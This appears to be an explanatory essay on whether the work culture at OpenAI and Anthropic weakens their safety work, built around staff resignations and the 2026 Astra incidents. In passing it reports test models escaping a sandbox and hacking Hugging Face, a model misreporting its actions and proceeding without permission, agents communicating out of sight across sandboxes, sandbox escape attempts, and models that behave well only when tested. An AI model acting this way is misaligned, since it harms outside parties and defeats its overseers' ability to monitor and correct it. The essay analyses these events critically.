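# Does the work culture of frontier AI companies undermine their safety work?

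## What frontier AI companies expect of their staff, and how safety decisions are made

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Suppose a safety team at one of them finds, a few days before a launch, that the model misreported what it did in some tests. The result may be a fluke, but checking it would take two weeks, and a rival is about to release its own model. Whether the company delays the launch depends partly on the evidence and the company's written rules. It also depends on the workplace, including whether the tester thinks a doubtful result is worth raising and how colleagues regard people who hold up launches.

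In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and blamed an "internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's claim concerns cultural expectations, the mostly unwritten workplace rules about how fast to work, how much to give and what to believe about the work.

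Safety work covers the research, testing, monitoring and reporting meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Evaluators measure whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Red-teamers attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Anthropic also pays outsiders to do this through a "bug bounty", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Alignment researchers study whether models act in line with human goals. Other staff build the monitoring systems and the sealed test environments ("sandboxes"), or write the safety reports that accompany a launch. Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make models more powerful. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, since the people who train a model also run it inside the environment meant to contain it.

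### From training run to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's development of the model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows who can intervene in this process.

While OpenAI trains a model, software inspects the model's activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious security breach looks likely, the safety, security and research teams should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Working staff can therefore stop a model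 without proof that the alert is real. OpenAI set out the rule in August, after the Hugging Face incident. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the company's responders had linked suspicious activity in June to the evaluation that later led to the hack, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

Tests compare the model with thresholds in the company's safety framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under the two levels in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and that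 it paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new standard. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

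Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision and can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the committee consists of part-time board members, and found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

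OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the closest public case to the scenario at the start of this section. During internal testing, researchers raised concerns that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI scrapped the release, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

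Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

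Leaders can also stop a release on their own initiative. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

At both companies, a safety team with a worrying result just before launch can advise, but a few executives decide. At other companies, it is often less clear who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear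 who had the final say or a veto. When the rules are vague, the outcome depends more on what the people involved in the decision expect of one another.

### Pace, position and mission

Frontier AI companies rarely write down the three expectations discussed here as rules for staff, so the evidence for them has to come from leaders' statements, company policies and the accounts of people who have worked there.

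The first is pace. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in his three and a half years there, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That is an average of one launch every three and a half months, but the gap can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. Robinson objected to a culture of "move fast and fix things", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Safety work can have deadlines too. Anthropic publishes dated safety goals to force progress on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. It completed one of them, an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months early.

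Staff also work under the expectation that their company will stay at the front of the field. The reasons are partly commercial, but the companies also cite safety. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency" both to advance and to prepare for similar developments outside the company. An employee who accepts this reasoning has to weigh the benefits of any delay against the safety risk of falling behind.

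Mission commitment is an employee's belief that the company's purpose is morally important and worth personal sacrifice. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called building AI "in service of humanity" the company's first commitment. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require its directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharma's disappointment implies that people there expect values to guide decisions. Mission commitment could push a safety decision either way, since one employee may insist on the two-week check while another may accept the risk to keep the company in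 the lead.

### How expectations could affect a decision

Four terms describe the routes by which a workplace can shape a judgement about risk.

**Safety culture** means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on risks. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The team did not understand what this meant, and the agents kept communicating for weeks. In a workplace with stronger habits, someone might have treated the messages as an incident on the day the team noticed them.

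**Production pressure** is pressure to deliver on schedule, which competes with safety for time and resources. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 (summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

**Normalization of deviance** is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet led to disaster. It is often applied to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) repeats the writer Johann Rehberger's example of companies dropping human checks on what a model does because "it worked last time".

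**Motivated reasoning** means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. A team eager to launch might rerun every test the model failed, in case the test was faulty, but never rerun the ones it passed. Each rerun is defensible, but rerunning only the failures biases the overall results towards release.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics of these workplaces often combine four claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that staff are strained, that their work is worse, that companies silence dissent, and that the resulting decisions are wrong.

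Strained staff can still produce sound work, at least for a while, and better tools can replace some of the hours. OpenAI responded to the report about shorter testing by saying that it relied on automated tools. Those tools may or may not have made up for the lost time, so the number of days alone does not show whether the testing was adequate.

Work can also fall short in a company where people speak freely. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Omitting these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is. The company disclosed the lapse itself, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

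A manager who dismisses a tester's objection to a harmless model makes the right decision about that model, but the damage comes later, when the tester keeps quiet about a harmful one. A company can also make the wrong decision without overruling anyone. In the published account of June 2026, nobody overruled OpenAI's responders, who looked at the suspicious activity and themselves advised that the test could continue.

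### What kinds of evidence exist

Resignation letters come from named people with inside knowledge, some of whom gave up a great deal to speak. But the letters are a skewed sample, because people who are content with how a company handles safety rarely publish an essay about it. The number of resignations is also a poor measure of complaints about safety work, because the letters vary in what they are about. Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in the same week, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

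Journalists can reach current employees, usually by promising anonymity. But readers can't tell whether the tester who called OpenAI's shorter testing "reckless" in 2025 spoke for a whole department or for one frustrated team.

Company documents are the best source on who is supposed to make safety decisions, but they are much weaker on what happens when a launch date is close. One limit Stelling and colleagues list for their own scoring is that a documented commitment may not reflect actual practice.

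Outside reviews could close that gap, but reviewers have so far seen little of the culture. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four research organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the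 information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Studies of other industries draw on long accident records and investigators with the power to demand documents, both of which the evidence on AI lacks. But their findings are hard to apply to AI companies. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices by learning from accidents over decades, whereas AI companies are preparing for harms that have not yet happened, from models that change with every launch. A study of an airline or a reactor can establish that deadlines make organisations of a certain kind less careful, but it cannot measure how large that effect is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

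## The view that the pace of launches crowds out care

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the view that frontier AI companies launch models too often to take enough care over each one. Robinson compares AI companies with airports and nuclear plants, drawing on his experience at OpenAI, where he oversaw the company's safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework.

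In the passages that appear in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, Robinson describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he says a company rushing from launch to launch is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", when the technology requires "something much closer to perfection the first time". Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reported that he thinks the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws and change the culture itself.

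### How the argument runs

OpenAI grew by releasing systems, watching what went wrong and strengthening its safeguards as problems appeared, a method it calls iterative deployment. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson grants that this "worked well" for chatbots. But he wrote that the present moment calls for humility, which does not come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence".

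That confidence affects safety work at OpenAI, which starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to the extracts in Mint. People who trust themselves to fix problems as they appear have less reason to spend weeks looking for them in advance. But if a company strengthens a safeguard only after something has got past it, incidents will keep happening. Robinson concludes that the method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He counts the attack on Hugging Face among these failures and considers such incidents typical of an industry that works so fast and so flexibly.

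Finally, agents can do more harm than chatbots. A failing chatbot usually gives someone a bad answer, but an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. Robinson imagines rogue agents that work like teams of hackers, never sleep and hold a hospital's computers for ransom. His greater fear is an irreversible loss of control, in which people could no longer shut an AI system down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that this would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, and that AI companies nonetheless work with far less redundancy than nuclear plants.

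Several news reports left out the condition attached to the essay's conclusion, as in The Business Times' headline *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson's sentence begins "If this is the situation". Asianet Newsable describes that situation as one in which capabilities advance so quickly that companies can no longer safely rely on learning from mistakes after they happen. Someone who expects slower progress could accept the rest of the argument and still reject the conclusion.

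### What Robinson saw and what he inferred

Robinson saw the pace firsthand while overseeing the safety reports for 12 launches, work that involved both test results and release dates. OpenAI's leadership agrees with him about the speed. In July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED. Chen added that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever as a result. Nobody disputes that OpenAI improves its safeguards in response to problems, or that the incidents of 2026 happened.

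Robinson infers the causal links between these facts. He could see colleagues fix problems late, but he could not observe that confidence was the reason. A company worried about falling behind a rival might also fix them late. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he posted a month before the essay that things at OpenAI were "changing significantly by the day", though he did not know whether they were changing fast enough. His claim that the culture is "broken" is therefore partly a judgement about how quickly it can change.

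The word "guarantees" is also an inference. If each launch carries, say, a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 46% over 12 launches (1 − 0.95¹²) and about 92% over 50. A company that keeps launching will almost certainly have a failure eventually, but this is true of any method that leaves some risk each time, though methods differ in how often failures happen.

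If the company adds a second safeguard that stops 95% of the failures the first one misses, the chance of a serious failure falls to 0.25% per launch, and to about 3% over 12 launches. This works only if the two safeguards fail independently. In the WBOI interview, Robinson gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box, but other checks keep the mistake from becoming a disaster. If the same tired mechanic performed every check, the extra checks would add little. A rushed launch creates a similar problem when one small team builds several safeguards on the same untested assumption.

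The claim that failures grow with capability is partly an observation and partly a forecast. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, which its early chatbots could not do. Loss of control has not happened, and Robinson told his interviewer he thought it was still "a little ways out".

### Two remedies

Robinson first wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He remarks that OpenAI lacks specialists in aviation and nuclear safety, according to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI*, a Polish report on the essay. This is one of his easier claims to check, since it requires only a list of staff and their previous jobs. Hiring such people would not be enough, because the practice he admires involves "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated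 like nuclear power plants*, and a company that launches every few weeks would have to slow down to adopt it.

Aviation and nuclear power also developed their safety practices by trial and error. Robinson proposes that AI companies borrow the lessons without repeating the accidents. That should work for general practices such as independent checks and planning for human error. It works less well for faults specific to AI. An expert on reactor safety does not know, for example, how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

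His second remedy addresses that gap. Before companies build systems significantly more capable than today's, he wants new science to ensure that models and their successors make safe choices when nobody is watching. This demands much more, because it would hold back capabilities until researchers solve a problem that has no agreed solution. Slower launches alone may not solve it. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a company that spends two more months on the same tests may learn nothing new. Even the most careful staff would need a new method, though a company's culture may determine whether it waits for one.

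Robinson also blamed the pace for his departure. By his account in Tom's Hardware, OpenAI moved so fast that it was nearly impossible to push for a change of thinking from inside.

### Jan Leike's earlier complaint

More than two years before Robinson's essay, someone more senior at the company made a similar complaint. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined (Fortune, 2024). He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In an appeal to the colleagues who remained, he said they could "ship" the cultural change the company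 needed.

Part of the disagreement was about computing power. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, but the team reportedly never received that share. Alignment researchers need chips for their experiments, and so do the teams that train new models and run products, so how a company divides its chips shows its priorities more concretely than what its leaders say about safety. Records of what the team requested and received would settle the dispute.

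Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, while Robinson objects to how fast it works and when it deals with problems. The two complaints call for different remedies, because a company could slow its launches without giving its alignment researchers enough chips, or give them plenty and still rush every release.

The team's other leader, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the same week and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Departing staff may have reasons to be polite, so Sutskever's statement is weak evidence that all was well. But the team's two leaders still said very different things in public about the company as they left.

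### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since Leike left. The table draws mainly on two TNW articles, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and moved its work into wider research |
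| AGI Readiness | Policy for the company and for society at large | It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Successor to Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months |
| Safety Systems | Model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities | It came under a joint head of research and safety in July 2026, as its own head left |
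| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of Safety Systems, joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run the team since 2024. Zeff gave no reason for Heidecke's departure, so it can't be counted as support for Robinson's view. Chen's memo placed the safety teams under Amelia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Chen argued that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and so less power to delay a product.

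Both arguments could be right. Someone who works beside the engineers is more likely to spot a fault in time, but may find it harder to insist on a delay if their manager is also responsible for the research schedule. Gizmodo pointed out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Chen's account of shorter release cycles shows that speed was a reason for the new structure, but not whether the structure made safety work better or worse.

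The dispute over the Preparedness team is narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI said it still had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had likewise reported that senior staff in existing teams now held these responsibilities. The remaining dispute is over whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. TNW set out the case for each arrangement. One central team can see all the risks together and answer for the overall judgement, but it can also become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on". In August, soon after the change, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from slowing down. OpenAI has not said who decided to restrict the work.

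Frequent reorganisation is a further problem for a company that relies on trial and error, because it needs people who remember what went wrong. Dylan Scandinaro led Preparedness for only about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI. He and others stayed at the company, so it may not have lost their knowledge. But a new team still has to learn which past failures are relevant to its work and who dealt with them.

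### OpenAI's reply and the case for learning from release

In response to Robinson, OpenAI said it keeps its models within what it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said. The company also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint.

Recent events gave the reply some support. In the week of the essay, OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had also suspended training of its most advanced models, as Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* noted. These events show that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but Robinson's charge is that it does so once a problem has already appeared. The training pause, which followed an attack on another company, fits that charge. The dropped launch is better evidence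 for OpenAI, because staff found the fault before the model reached the public.

Another general defence of iterative deployment is that real use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. A few hundred testers cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try. Releasing models in small steps also gives a company a chance to find new faults while its models are still fairly weak. If it kept its models private for years and then released a very powerful one, it would meet all the faults at once. Robinson's own worry about models that recognise tests strengthens this defence, since a model that behaves differently under test may show its faults only in real use.

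Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics until the summer of 2026, described the work as "constantly building the plane while flying it", according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of failure. Trial and error works only if someone notices the error, the harm is small enough to repair, and the fix comes before the next, more serious error. Chatbots often met these conditions. A user who received an offensive answer could report it, and the company could adjust the model.

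Iterative deployment relies on correcting mistakes after release, which is less often possible with agents. If an agent steals private records, closing the gap it used won't make them private again. After a complete loss of control, there might be no later version to improve. A defender of iterative deployment could reply that smaller failures give warning of larger ones, and OpenAI did tighten its rules after the Hugging Face attack. But this works only if the worst failures resemble milder ones that come first, and a model that behaved well until it could resist being shut down would give no such warning.

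The defence is weakest for harm that occurs before release. Gradual release, limits on access and reports from users could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Hugging Face was harmed by models it had not chosen to use. OpenAI can learn from each stage of a model's development before it allows the next, but it has no earlier stage to learn from when it begins the first, which is research in a sandbox.

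Anthropic's figures, as reported by Asianet Newsable, show that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 1,000 similar runs would produce about 15 attempts, and the sandbox would have to stop all of them.

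## The view that belief in the mission bends judgement

Robinson thought that people at OpenAI were too confident that they could fix problems later. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, worries about colleagues who take the dangers of AI very seriously. Someone who believes that their company is the world's best hope has a moral reason as well as a commercial one to keep it ahead. On this view, wanting to do good can lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

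Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He thinks that Anthropic selects altruistic people, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is driven by "an immense care for the world". He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, so proof that Anthropic's staff mean well wouldn't refute his criticism.

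### From altruism to staying ahead

Written out as premises, the reasoning that worries Zarkesh runs like this:

1. Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good with powerful AI.
2. Anthropic's lead therefore protects the world.
3. A safety measure that puts the lead at risk must therefore clear a high bar.
4. Distrust of rivals becomes useful to Anthropic, because the case for staying ahead depends on it.

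A careful person could accept the reasoning as far as the high bar. The point about distrust is a psychological prediction about what will happen to people, and to a company, once they have accepted the rest.

Whether staff think a safety delay is worthwhile can depend on their opinion of a rival, as an invented example shows. Suppose a two-month delay for extra testing gives a rival a 10% chance of taking the lead, and staff think a catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely if that rival leads than if their own company does. By their estimate, the delay adds 2 points of risk (10% of 20), so it makes sense only if the testing removes more than 2 points. If they put the difference between the companies at 5 points, the threshold falls to half a point. Testing that removes 1 point of risk would therefore justify the delay in the second case but not in the first, even though the model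 is the same.

Staff can rerun a test of their own model, but they can't look inside a rival company to see how it would behave with a more powerful one. Their estimate of the rival's behaviour, which sets the standard, is therefore the hardest for them to check.

Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic has sped up the whole race, a large harm that the usual reasoning leaves out. By his account, Anthropic pushed the frontier forward and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He says it also helped Chinese developers, who gained from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. If Zarkesh is right, a delay at Anthropic would also reduce the risk from other companies' models, and the bar should be lower than the calculation above suggests.

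Anthropic said in 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). By the same reasoning, someone who believes that the lead itself protects the world will seldom see the tension that this promise depends on, because they regard moving fast as a safety measure.

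Zarkesh cites changes in Anthropic's strategy as evidence. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it regarded progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also lists two safety policies that he says Anthropic gave up because of competition. One is the commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The other is a plan to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store what business customers send to its models. Anthropic dropped this plan, which would have given it more data to search for misuse.

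These changes all go in the direction that Zarkesh's argument predicts. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's leaders revised their strategy because the situation had changed. One company's restraint might have slowed the field when few companies could build frontier models, but it would have achieved less once several could. An honest reassessment and a biased one would have produced the same policy, so the direction of the changes does not show which occurred.

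### When doubt threatens the doubter

Zarkesh thinks that individuals, as well as the company, have an incentive to distrust rivals. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to think that their work may do harm. He found it unsettling that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. This discomfort also affects how people see other companies, because "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

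An engineer who joined Anthropic because they thought no other company could be trusted has to ask whether their work was necessary if they hear that OpenAI has become more careful. A colleague who joined for the salary loses nothing by believing the news, but this engineer has a reason to look for flaws in it and may be clever enough to find some.

Zarkesh adds that biases are hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them. He already doubted Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he did not fully appreciate the extent of his "own motivated reasoning" until he left. He now calls his earlier view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

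The Washington Post found similar beliefs when it interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which carries extracts from the Post's article, quotes a former employee who describes a pervasive attitude that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". This is close to Zarkesh's second premise. The former employee, who left in 2026, is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether this is a new witness or someone who has also criticised the company by name.

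The Post also reported that Anthropic screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager may have been joking, but the screening still matters for Zarkesh's argument. If a company hires people partly because they share its outlook, their agreement is weak evidence that the outlook is correct.

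### Coxon's comparison of two companies

Jacob Coxon can compare Anthropic with OpenAI from experience. He worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He resigned on September 8, 2026, in a series of posts on X that drew more than 115 million views. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that departing staff had until then aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI.

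Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He later told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead.

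This is the belief that Zarkesh describes, reported more than two months earlier by someone who had worked elsewhere. But Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His testimony therefore supports the claim that the belief exists at Anthropic, but provides little evidence about whether it has changed a safety decision.

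Coxon's job also limited what he could see. He moved into safety research only a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that a former OpenAI colleague called him a "normal researcher" and that he was not known for speaking up about safety. He could hear how colleagues talked about the race, but had less chance to watch a safety team decide whether a model was fit for release.

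There is little financial reason to doubt Coxon. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which might profit from criticism of Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as openly.

His comparison is nevertheless a problem for the view that belief bends judgement. If two companies are both racing, and the staff of one grasp the danger while many at the other do not, belief in the mission may not be what drives either of them. Competition could push both, with belief only giving Anthropic's staff a nobler reason for what they would have done anyway. Coxon's own conclusion leans this way. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on his interview with The Wall Street Journal, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but decided that no company could responsibly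 build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that developers carry on because of both commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals are less responsible, as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

Even if both companies behave alike, the remedy depends on why they do. Teaching staff about catastrophic risk might change behaviour at a company where many have not thought about it. It would do little at Anthropic, where by Coxon's account staff already know about the risk, and where they hurry partly because they fear the technology.

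### What Sharma's letter supports

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards team at Anthropic, which put him closer to safety decisions than either Coxon or Zarkesh. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, where he posted his resignation letter as mrinank, he wrote that living by one's values was hard partly because of the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He names no decision that went wrong and does not say where the pressures came from. They could have come from deadlines, customers, or the wish to stay ahead for the world's sake, and only the last would support Zarkesh's argument. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

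A footnote partly explains the vagueness. Sharma described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing, so people outside Anthropic can't check what he meant. One document's title refers to strengthening the company's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability".

In the letter, Sharma also praised his colleagues' "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He was especially proud of recent work on internal transparency, which he described as helping the company to live its values. So a senior safety researcher thought that good intentions at Anthropic needed some mechanism to maintain them, which is a milder claim than that the intentions themselves did damage.

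### Research on wrongdoing for the company's sake

Psychologists have studied a related problem outside AI, in which employees act unethically to benefit their employer, for example by hiding a product's faults from customers. They call this "unethical pro-organizational behavior". Much of the research concerns organisational identification, the degree to which people treat belonging to an organisation as part of who they are.

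Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, ran two field studies of employees. They expected people who identified strongly with their organisation to be more likely to behave unethically on its behalf, especially if they also believed strongly in returning favours. In both studies, strong identifiers were more likely to behave this way when they held that belief strongly. Bingham described the people at risk as very conscientious employees, "people who are pleasers", according to KSL's *Professor*.

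The part about favours complicates Zarkesh's argument. Umphress and colleagues suggest that such employees may expect the organisation to reward them later, which is at least partly self-interest. Other research has linked this behaviour more closely to self-interest than to a wish to help. Zarkesh describes people who protect a company because they think the world needs it, and it is unclear whether the finding extends to them.

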